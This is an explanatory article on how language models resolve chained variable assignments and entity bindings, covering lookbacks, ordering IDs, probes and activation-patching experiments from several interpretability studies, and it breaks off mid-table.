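# How Language Models Resolve Chained Variable Assignments by Pointers and Lookbacks

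## What is a chain of variable assignments, and how can one see a model resolve it?

In programming, an assignment attaches a name to a value. The line a = 5 gives the variable a the value 5, and the line b = a gives b whatever value a has. Several such lines can form a chain, in which each line names the variable before it and the trail ends at a constant. Code is full of these chains, and a language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants) often has to resolve one without any written working. Researchers study how it does so with short artificial programs such as this one:

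```
a = 5
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
c?
```

The answer is 5, but the line for c contains only the name b, and the line for b contains only the name a. The lines d = 2 and e = d are a distractor, a second chain that doesn't affect c. Because of it, picking the number nearest to the question gives 2, which is wrong. Picking the first number in the program gives the right answer, but only because of the line order. If the two distractor lines were moved to the top, the first number would be 2 and the nearest would be 5.

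A model can still answer many questions correctly by guessing from position. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer (the network design behind most current language models) from scratch on programs of sixteen assignments and a question. At first the model's accuracy was about chance level, 12%. For thousands of training steps after that, it scored around 56%, largely by giving the number on the first or second line. The program generator tended to put the constants of long chains near the top, so the model could be right more than half of the time without following any chain. Its accuracy rose above 99% only later in training.

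### Terms and counting

The lines for a, b and c form an *assignment chain*, and the constant at its start, 5, is the *root value*. *Chain length* is the number of assignments in the chain, including the constant's own line, so this chain has length 3. Wu and colleagues count the same way but call it "referential depth". Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) also count this way in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, a study of large pretrained models. A *link* is one step from a variable to the variable on its right-hand side, so a chain of length 3 has two links, from c to b and from b to a. A line's *parent line* defines the variable on that line's right-hand side. For example, the parent line of c = b is b = a.

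*Binding* is the association of a name with its value. To *dereference* a variable is to follow its reference and fetch the value. For c, this means going through b and a to 5. A conventional computer does this with addressable memory, where a variable names a location that holds the value. Transformers have no such component, so training has to produce a substitute.

### What a transformer does with the program

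A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. In the programs of Wu and colleagues each line takes four tokens: the variable, the equals sign, the right-hand side and the line break. For every token the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of *layers* updates these vectors one layer after another. Researchers call the running vector at a token position the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe each layer as adding two things to it:

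new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any step from the line for c to the line for b requires attention.

Each layer contains several attention *heads* that work in parallel. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of the available positions, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values at those positions according to the weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. (Inside attention, "query" and "value" are technical terms and do not refer to the question about c or the number bound to it.)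 McCormick (2025), drawing on an earlier analysis of transformer circuits, treats selecting which positions a head reads from and determining what it adds to the residual stream as two largely independent processes. This separation is useful for chains because a head can find the line for b by matching the name b and then copy something else from that line, such as a number or a further reference.

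In these language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the 5 in the top line therefore cannot contain anything about b, c or the question. In the line c = b, the vector at the left-hand c cannot contain the reference to b, which comes later, so Wu and colleagues look for the relevant information at the right-hand token of each line. Similarly, a head can use only what earlier layers have written, so a step that needs another step's result must happen in a later layer. Some algorithms can still cover long chains in fewer layers than one per link.

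### Two ways to arrive at 5

One procedure is to copy the value forward as the model reads each line. At b = a, a head finds the line for a and copies 5 to the line for b. At c = b, a head in a later layer copies 5 from there to the line for c. When the question arrives, 5 is already on the line for c, and one more step fetches it. The model would have to treat the distractor the same way, copying 2 to the line for e, because nothing yet marks those lines as irrelevant.

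In another procedure, the model doesn't resolve the references until the question arrives. At the line for b it stores only that b refers to a, and at the line for c only that c refers to b. At the question, it goes from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 5. Each of these retrievals could be a lookback, described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), in which a later token holds a pointer that matches an address at an earlier token. The model could also mix procedures. For example, it could pass along which chain each line belongs to, but not the number, and leave only the last part of the search until the question.

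If a program assigns each variable only once, forward copying and reference following always give the same answer. A test with distractors can expose a model that guesses by position, but both of these procedures would pass it. Errors on longer chains would not distinguish them either, since both procedures need more sequential steps as the chain grows. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests establish what a model does, but verifying how it does so requires analysing its internal computation.

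### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To look for forward copying, one could run a model on several hundred programs, record the residual stream at the right-hand token of the line for c, and train a linear probe to predict the root value from that vector. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the vector contains the root value. Jin and colleagues instead train a probe to predict which of two chains a line belongs to. They train it on 450 programs, test it on 150, and count a line as readable if accuracy reaches 75%, where guessing gives 50%. A line's chain depends on the references, not on the constant at the root, so this probe can detect progress along a chain even if the model has not copied any value forward.

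Finding the number on the line for c does not show that the model uses it, since it might be a by-product that no later layer reads. A large probe may also learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes. If the vector at the question contained all the program's names and constants in raw form, a big enough classifier could work out the chain on its own, and a researcher might credit the language model with the result. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a similar concern that a complex probe may pick up features the network never uses. Linear probes reduce the risk because they can do little computation themselves.

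Wu and colleagues trained linear probes at the line breaks to recover the full table of variables and their current values. In the best layer, the probe got the whole table right in 8.9% of cases and the value of an individual assigned variable in 30.9%, although the model answered more than 99.9% of test programs correctly. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. The probe result alone supports only the narrower claim that no single position holds the complete table in a form that a linear probe can decode, since each line could still hold its own value.

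### Interchange interventions

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, replaces an internal activation with the one from a second, altered input. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such techniques to non-experts, divides the experiment into two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model reads the original program and answers 5. In the second, it reads an altered program with a = 8 in the top line and answers 8, and the researcher saves its internal states. In the third, the model reads the original program again, but the researcher overwrites the residual stream at one position and one layer with the saved state. If the answer changes to 8, that state carried the root value and later layers used it. Repeating this for every position and layer produces a map of where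 the model carries the root value.

The map covers only what differs between the two programs, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress. Changing 5 to 8 traces the value. It reveals nothing about the references, which are identical in both programs. To trace the pointer, one leaves the numbers alone and redirects c = b to c = d, so that the altered program gives 2. (Redirecting it to e would also give 2 and would keep the chain at length 3.) Forward copying and reference following predict different maps:

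| Change in the altered program | Where its state goes into the original run | Answer under forward copying | Answer under reference following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 becomes 8 | right-hand token of b = a, middle layers | 8 | 5 |
| 5 becomes 8 | right-hand token of c = b, somewhat later layers | 8 | 5 |
| 5 becomes 8 | the question, last layers | 8 | 8 |
| c = b becomes c = d | right-hand token of that line, early layers | 2 | 2 |
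| c = b becomes c = d | the question, before the number has arrived there | 5 | 2 |

If the model uses forward copying, only a finished number passes from the line for c to the question, so redirecting a pointer and changing a value start to affect the question at the same layer. If it uses reference following, redirecting the pointer affects the question at an earlier layer than changing the value does.

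Experiments have produced both kinds of map. In Wu and colleagues' small transformer, the number moves along the lines of the chain in many programs. In Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 36 layers, Jin and colleagues found that the root value stays at its source until about layer 32, almost regardless of whether the chain has one line or four. The effects of redirected pointers reach the question earlier, starting with the nearest pointer. Tracing the value alone would have shown a single late jump in Qwen3-8B, but not how the model selected that number over the others.

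Many effects are partial, and a simple count of changed answers would miss them. Jin and colleagues therefore work with logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. They also run the swap in the other direction, putting a state from the original program into the altered run and measuring how much of the original answer returns. Let g be the logit of 5 minus the logit of 8. The restored share is

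S = (g with the restored state − g altered) / (g original − g altered)

If g is 6 in the original run, −6 in the altered run and 3 after the restoration, then S = 9/12, or 0.75. The shares at different positions need not add up to one, and a single share can be negative or greater than one. For their detailed traces, the researchers keep only pairs in which the model answers both programs correctly, so the traces give little evidence of how the computation goes wrong.

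If inserting a state changes the answer from 5 to 8, that state was sufficient to carry the new number in that context, though it may not have been the only route. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the number elsewhere can keep the answer at 5 even if the tested position normally matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when a researcher disrupts the usual ones, and cite a study in which these made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

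The intervention may also create the mechanism it seems to reveal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a network into states outside its natural range, and constructs cases in which such a state activates a hidden pathway that still gives the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in ordinary language models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, no more than 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That method searches for an effective intervention while avoiding the directions most likely to be genuine. Swapping in the state from a program with a = 8 involves no such search, and the model produced that state on an ordinary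 input, so the risk is probably smaller here. Some risk remains because a check of individual neurons can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

None of these methods depends on the notation of code. Jin and colleagues also tested chains in English, with sentences of the form "B means the same as A". A short arithmetic story can have the same structure:

Anna has 5 apples, and Ben has as many as Anna. Carla has as many as Ben.

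When a model is asked how many apples Carla has, it may already have attached a 5 to Ben and to Carla while processing the sentences, or it may trace back through Ben to Anna only after the question. If the people in the story also give, receive and buy things, each link also requires a calculation. A wrong total for Carla could then come from a number the model stored incorrectly early on, or from a lookup at the end that went to the wrong person.

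## How does a language model look back to retrieve a value bound earlier?

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced a lookup at question time in detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025; revised version at ICLR 2026), although their stories were about drinks and involved no arithmetic. They examined Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

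Attention has to bring "coffee" from the story to that colon. It also has to select the right token, because "beer" appears in a sentence of almost the same form.

### Pointer, address and payload

A *lookback*, as Prakash and colleagues define it, retrieves information in four steps:

1. While processing the story, the model forms a piece of reference information at some token, such as a code for "second character" at Carla's name. This is the source.
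2. Attention copies the source to a later token that holds something the model may need, such as "coffee". The copy is the *address*, and the content beside it is the *payload*.
3. When the question arrives, attention also copies the source towards the end of the prompt. This copy is the *pointer*.
4. An attention head at the end compares the pointer with the addresses in the story. The address with the same source matches best, so the head reads from that token and adds the payload to the residual stream at the end.

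The pointer contains nothing about the payload. It can select "coffee" only because a copy of the same source is already stored there.

The comparison in the last step is the ordinary query-key match of attention. Let r(t) be the residual stream at the token that does the looking back and r(s) the residual stream at an earlier token. The head computes

q = W_Q r(t) and k(s) = W_K r(s)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. The share of attention that goes to the earlier token is proportional to

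exp(q · k(s) / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer is a component of r(t) that W_Q carries into the query, and the address is a component of r(s) that W_K carries into the key. The two components don't have to look the same in the residual stream, but they must line up after the matrices have transformed them.

### Ordering IDs

In these stories, the source is an *ordering ID*, a code for whether an entity is the first or second of its kind in the text. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. The bottle is the first object and the cup the second. Beer and coffee, which the researchers call states, are the first and second state. Replacing Carla with Dana doesn't change these IDs, but moving Carla's sentence to the front does.

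The project page for *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* credits the idea to earlier work by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who in 2024 found a small subspace of the hidden states (a limited set of directions in the vector at each token) that encodes order. They could change which attribute a model associated with an entity by editing the vectors along these directions. A pointer could also encode something other than order. For instance, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that refers to the item itself.

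The model uses ordering IDs to bind the parts of an event. After it processes "coffee", the residual stream at that token contains the IDs of Carla and the cup, the ID of coffee as the second state, and the word itself. The residual stream at "beer" contains the corresponding information about Bob and the bottle.

### Two lookbacks in series

The model then retrieves the answer in two steps. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer is the character and object IDs from the question, and the payload is the ordering ID of the matching state. In the *answer lookback*, the pointer is that ordering ID, and the payload is the word for the state.

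Small vectors can stand in for the IDs. Let (1, 0) mean first and (0, 1) mean second, and write the character and object IDs one after the other:

| Token | Character and object IDs | State ID | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | beer |
| coffee | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | coffee |

The question about Carla and the cup gives the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1). Its dot products with the two addresses are

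- with beer: 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0
- with coffee: 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2

Suppose that the learned matrices and the division by √d together multiply each dot product by 4. The scores are then 0 and 8. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(8) is about 2,981, "coffee" gets 99.97% of the attention and "beer" gets 0.03%. The head averages the two state IDs with these weights:

0.0003 × (1, 0) + 0.9997 × (0, 1) = (0.0003, 0.9997)

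This is almost exactly the code for the second state, and it now acts as a pointer. A head in a later layer compares it with the state IDs at the two drinks and gets dot products of 0.0003 and 0.9997. With the same factor of 4, about 98% of the attention goes to "coffee", and this time the head retrieves the word.

The answer lookback uses the payload of the binding lookback as its pointer, so the two retrievals form a chain, like a pointer to a pointer in C. The answer lookback therefore has to happen in a later layer. In an assignment program, the line c = b could similarly hold an address that stands for c and a payload that stands for b.

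The toy model also shows where the account is incomplete. If the question is what Bob believes the *cup* contains, the pointer is (1, 0, 0, 1), which matches half of each address, so attention splits evenly between beer and coffee. The correct answer is "unknown", because Bob didn't fill the cup and nothing in the story lets him see Carla do it. The paper's pseudocode has branches only for the two questions that match an event.

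### How the researchers tested it

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe). Most existing benchmarks were too hard for the models, and their stories were difficult to edit one piece at a time. In one story from BigToM, an older benchmark, someone opens a gate and releases flood water. If an edited version keeps the gate closed, the flood no longer makes sense. CausalToM has four templates, which the researchers filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. They can change any name, object or state without affecting the rest of the story.

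Many models can't do this task reliably. Of the fifteen the researchers tested, only three exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% without them and 9% with them. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's scores are 95.7% without them and 99% with them in the main text, but 95.2% and 92.3% in an appendix table based on ten runs of 100 samples. Before studying the model's internal workings, the researchers removed every sample it answered wrongly.

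They wrote their hypothesis as a short program with a variable for each pointer, address and payload. Then they changed one variable in the program, recorded the program's new answer, and swapped the activations in the language model that they thought corresponded to that variable. The score for each swap is the share of story pairs in which the language model gives the same answer as the program. Each experiment used 80 pairs. The table lists the main swaps for a story in which the original answer is "coffee".

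| Target of the swap | Tokens | Layers with the predicted effect | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: character and object IDs | names and objects in the story | 20 to 34 | beer |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | both drinks in the story | 33 to 38 (strongest) | beer |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | final colon | 34 to 52 | beer |
| Payload of the answer lookback | final colon | after 56 | tea, from the second story |

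To find the source, the researchers used a second story in which Carla and the cup come first, Bob and the bottle come second, and both drinks are new. They put the states of the names and objects from this story into the original run, so Carla's name now carried the code for a first character. They froze the states at "beer" and "coffee" to keep the addresses there unchanged. The question about Carla therefore produced a pointer to the first event, and the model answered "beer".

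A control experiment made the same change but let the states at the drinks update. The pointer and the addresses then changed together and still matched, so the program predicts no change in the answer. The model no longer gave "beer" at a high rate. This is good evidence for the two copies, because freezing the states at the drinks would have made no difference if the ordering IDs affected the answer through the pointer alone.

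For the addresses, the second story contained the same two events in reverse order. The researchers replaced the state at "beer" with the one from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the words' ordering IDs while leaving the words in place. In early layers the swap didn't switch the answer, which fits the hypothesis, since the vectors there would hold the words but not yet the codes from the rest of the sentence.

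The pointer reaches the final token, the colon, through the question. Separate swaps located the character ID at the character's name in the question and the object ID at the word for the object. Attention then moves both IDs to the colon.

### An answer that neither run gives

The swap at the colon gives the most striking result. Carla's cup comes second and contains coffee in the original story, but comes first and contains tea in the other. The researchers put the state at the colon from the tea story into the coffee story. The model would answer "tea" if that state carried a copy of the word, and would still answer "coffee" if the state didn't affect the answer.

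When the swap was made between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer" in nearly every case. Neither run gives this answer on its own, and the tea story need not mention beer. The inserted state must have carried something like "the first one", which the model then applied to the original story, where the first drink is beer. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea" in nearly every case, so by then the state at the colon already contained the word. The researchers conclude that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

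The researchers could also swap only a small part of the vector. This model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, but they needed to swap only 20 for the pointer and 33 for the word. To find these dimensions, they trained a mask on 80 examples so that the swap would produce the predicted answer, and used another 80 for validation.

The swaps described earlier for a = 5, b = a, c = b could not separate a pointer from a finished answer, because a redirected pointer would give the same answer as the altered program. The design of the belief study solves this problem. Suppose the altered program redirects c = b to c = d and also changes the constants so that a is 8 and d is 9, which makes its answer 9. Inserting a state from its question into the original program should then give 2, the original value of d, if the state carries only the reference to d, or 9 if it carries a copied answer.

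The answer "beer" shows that the colon token held a reference, but not which one. It would result if the token held the ID of the second story's answer, as the two-lookback account requires, or if it held the IDs of the first character and first object, with no binding lookback completed yet. In principle, a single lookback could even be enough, because the token that holds the word "coffee" also holds the IDs of Carla and the cup. The evidence for a separate binding step comes more from the swaps at the drink tokens, which work best in layers 33 to 38, long before the word reaches the colon.

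### Separating the request from the resolved pointer

A later experiment distinguishes these two kinds of reference, though in a model that also takes images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model (VLM) whose language part has 36 layers. Sen Sharma and Bau, two members of the team, also worked on the belief study. The team showed the model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape.

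Each experiment pairs an original run with a second run that uses a different image and a different question. For example, the original question might be about the star and the second about the heart. The researchers arranged the panels so that each kind of information a swap could transfer would lead to a different letter. If the inserted state held the request "find the heart", the model would give the letter in the original image's heart. If it held a pointer to the panel already selected in the second run, the model would give the letter in that panel of the original image.

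When the state at the final colon was swapped in from the second run at layers 23 to 29, the model output the letter in the chosen panel. It output the letter in the original image's heart in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. The colon's state therefore held the result of a search rather than the request for one. From layer 30 on, the swap transferred the second run's finished answer in at least 95% of cases. The order is the same as in the belief study, with a reference first and the content later, but here the model had clearly already resolved the reference.

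The team also tested the query-key match directly. Swapping whole residual states, as in most of the belief experiments, moves all of the information at a token and doesn't isolate the match. Prakash and colleagues did compare the pointer's subspace with the model's weights and found that the query matrices of some later heads read from it, but this comparison does not involve an intervention. Gandikota and colleagues swapped queries and keys separately at the word for the shape, where the search takes place:

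| Swapped from the second run | What the model then looks for | Share of cases with the predicted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | the heart, in the original image | 81.0% |
| Image keys for 8 heads | the star, at its place in the second image | 83.1% |
| Both | the heart, at its place in the second image | 95.0% |

In each case the model still took the letter from the original image. So the queries carried what to look for and the keys carried which item was in which place, as the lookback account predicts. Giving the main matching heads the second image's values instead left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. Another group of 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, moved the resolved pointer from the word for the shape to the colon.

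Oh and Demberg (2026), who have no connection to that team, found a similar division between selecting a position and fetching its content. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, they gave language models short texts about boxes whose contents are swapped before the question. In one test on Gemma2-9B, they took only the attention pattern of a group of heads (the weights that determine which tokens the heads read) from a second prompt, whose answer was at a different position, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. This raised the score of the original prompt's word at that position, "rabbit", by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had different words but its answer was at the same position as the original's, and the score of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The attention pattern had changed which position the model retrieved from without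 carrying over the second prompt's word. Oh and Demberg compare this step to a lookback.

### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles these stories with a third retrieval, the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who sees whom, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to later tokens as a pointer. To test this, they took states from a second story in which the character can see the other one. Replacing the states of the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the states of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did, which is expected if a pointer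 and an address have to match. The researchers couldn't determine the payload. They speculate that it is the ordering ID of the observed character, partly because the answers got worse when they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences.

### How lookbacks differ from induction heads

Lookbacks resemble *induction heads*. If a text contains A followed by B and then A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads do this. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the residual stream at B also contains information about A. At the second A, a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to B and copy it. The process takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025)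 points out, B and the second A share no information at first.

In lookback terms, the copy of A stored at B is an address, and B is the payload. The model does not copy a pointer, because A appears again in the text and can serve as the query. Prakash and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference from a lookback, in which the model copies the source to both the token that holds the information and the token that will need it. These copies let the final colon retrieve "coffee", although a colon has no particular connection to Carla or her cup.

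That divide seems too strong for the search itself, since both mechanisms compare a query with a stored copy. What they retrieve matters more for chains. Under the definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an induction head raises the score of the token it attends to. The binding lookback instead retrieves an ordering ID, which another head must follow to reach the answer. To get from c to b in a program, a model could search for an earlier occurrence of the name c, much as an induction head does. To continue to a, it must then search for the b it retrieved.

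### Why a model might learn this

The question comes after the story, so the model has to process the story without it. Two characters and two objects allow four possible questions, and the number grows quickly in longer stories. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this makes it useful for the model to store information from the story together with addresses, in case a later token needs it. Once the question appears, the model can build a pointer and fetch only the relevant item.

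The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as an intuition and didn't test it by training models. It also doesn't rule out forward copying in other tasks, such as programs with only a few short chains, where copying every value may take few resources.

Models can also answer questions about beliefs without a lookback. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that when a text states a belief outright, the information reaches the same internal slot for the value without one. Whether a model uses a lookback may depend on whether it has to derive the answer from the events in the story.

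### What the stories leave open

The main experiments use stories with two events. With only two drinks, a swap that reverses the selection always leads to the other drink, so "the first state" is hard to distinguish from "not the second". The researchers repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three objects and three states, and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. These tests used only stories without visibility sentences, because none of the three larger models they tried could reliably solve the longer stories that included such sentences.

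The two-event results also held in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 samples per experiment. The team lacked the computing power to look for the small subspaces in these models, so it swapped only whole residual states. On BigToM, Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed a similar sequence, with the answer pointer at the colon in layers 33 to 51 and the answer word there after layer 59. But the pointer occupied substantially different dimensions than in CausalToM. The model may therefore repeat the same procedure without a fixed set of directions for pointers, and a tool trained to find pointers in one kind of text may miss them in another.

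Because the researchers excluded wrong answers, the results don't show whether the model, when it fails, built the wrong pointer, stored the wrong address or never completed the binding lookback. The contents of the bottle and the cup also never change, so the model never has to choose between an old and a new binding.

The chain in these experiments is also internal to the model. The stories never say that Carla's drink is the same as Bob's, or that one cup has the contents of another. The model needs two lookbacks, one from the character and object to a state ID and one from that ID to a word, even when a story states the answer in a single sentence. In an assignment chain, the text determines how many references the model has to follow.

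## What does the pointer encode: order, name or the item itself?

In the belief stories, the pointer to Carla's coffee is an ordering ID meaning "second". A pointer could also hold the name from the question or a code for the answer itself, and in an ordinary prompt all three would lead to the same word. The difference matters more in a program, where there may be many lines to tell apart and a line may contain another name instead of a number.

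### Binding IDs

An early account of binding left open what the pointer encodes. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b prompts stating, for example, that Anna lives in the capital of Peru and Ben in the capital of Japan, and then asked for Ben's city. They proposed that the model adds an abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair:

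vector at the k-th name = f(name) + b_name(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + b_country(k)

Here f and g represent the words, and the two b vectors represent the ID. When asked about Ben, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

The researchers averaged the vectors at the first country and at the second country separately over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. This roughly cancels the effects of individual countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs, b_country(2) − b_country(1). They swapped the countries' IDs by adding this difference to the vector at Peru and subtracting it from the vector at Japan. The model then matched Anna with Japan and Ben with Peru, and accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' IDs instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs,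 and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

In another test, they changed the positions attention used for the stored vectors, so that the two names appeared to trade places. The answers hardly changed, so the ID is part of the stored vector, and the model doesn't need to work it out from the token's location when the question arrives. IDs also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, IDs taken from prompts about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 33% for guessing.

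The mechanism was not universal. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, stored an option's letter directly in the vector at the option's text, without an abstract ID.

### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order of mention could serve as the tag. Their texts listed seven objects and the boxes that held them, followed by a question about what one box contained. They took the vectors at the box's name in the question and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction by the box's place in the list.

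The researchers then pushed the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. One list was, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and four gave "string". Dai and colleagues suggest that each place in the list occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or skip the next.

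Dai and colleagues also put filler words of different lengths in front of the list, which moved every token without changing the order. The direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with token position. It also persisted when the text mentioned a box and an object together without saying that one was in the other. The code therefore seems to record order of mention, and binding comes from matching that order. Because they examined only vectors in the question, they could change the pointer but did not find the addresses in the list. The later belief study located both the pointer and the addresses.

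### Three mechanisms

Seven pairs is still a short list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 groups, where a *group* is the set of items that one clause binds together, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale". They define three ways to retrieve an item:

- The *positional mechanism* uses the group's place in the list. If Tim is in the fourth group, the pointer is "fourth".
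- The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question. The pointer is "Tim", and it matches a copy of the name stored at the item Tim loves.
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer that comes from the answer and leads back to it. If Tim loves tea, the pointer identifies "tea".

The reflexive mechanism, in which the model must find a pointer to the answer before fetching the answer itself, makes sense when the answer comes before the word in the question. Suppose "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list and the question is "Who loves tea?" Attention can't carry "tea" back to the earlier token "Tim", so "Tim" can't hold "tea" as an address. But the token "tea" in the list can store a pointer to "Tim". The model can attend from "tea" in the question to "tea" in the list, copy that pointer to the end of the prompt, and use it there to fetch "Tim".

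The team tested this route in Gemma-2-2B, which normally answered 98% of the questions in this test correctly. When they blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came last in its clause, so that a lexical pointer could work, accuracy was still 90% even with attention blocked from the word in the question to every item in the list at all layers. A lexical pointer needs only the word in the question, but the model has to fetch a reflexive pointer from the list first.

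### Making the mechanisms disagree

To see which pointer controls the answer, the researchers paired two prompts:

| Prompt | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Altered | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They took the state at the final token of the altered prompt and inserted it into the original run, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

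| Mechanism | Pointer in the inserted state | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the inserted state could contain the word itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the team replaced "pie" in the altered prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the original. Swapping the state at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but swapping it one layer later did. The earlier state therefore held a pointer that needed a matching item in the list, and the later state held the word.

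The study tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their music and their instruments. It also tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more tasks, including questions about Python dictionaries.

With 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others followed the lexical or reflexive pointer, and most of the rest came from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated. Besides position, the model relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its clause, mainly on the lexical pointer when it came last, and on both when it came between two other items.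 The pattern held across the nine models, and rewording the clauses did not change it in the two models tested.

These percentages describe cases where the researchers made the mechanisms conflict. Normally the mechanisms agree, and when the researchers made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose the item they shared. A mechanism that rarely determines the answer in a conflict may still contribute to ordinary answers.

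### Why order becomes unreliable in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = l} + w_ref · 1{i = r}

The numbers p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on where p is in the list. Each 1{…} is one if the condition inside is true and zero otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can also vary with the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

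Order thus raises the scores of a whole neighbourhood, while each of the other pointers raises the score of one item. In an invented example where w_pos is 10 and σ is 0.5, the correct group scores 7.98 and its neighbour 1.08, so the correct item is about 1,000 times as likely as the neighbouring one. If σ is 3, the scores are 1.33 and 1.26, and the correct item is only 7% more likely. Order then narrows the search to part of the list, and the name selects the item. Adding a lexical term of 3 to the correct item's score makes it about 22 times as likely as its neighbour.

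The formula reproduced the model's behaviour well. The team collected answers from Gemma-2-2B on the musician task for all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, with 150 interventions for each. They fitted the formula to 70% of the resulting distributions and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual distributions, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that 1 is a perfect match:

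| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
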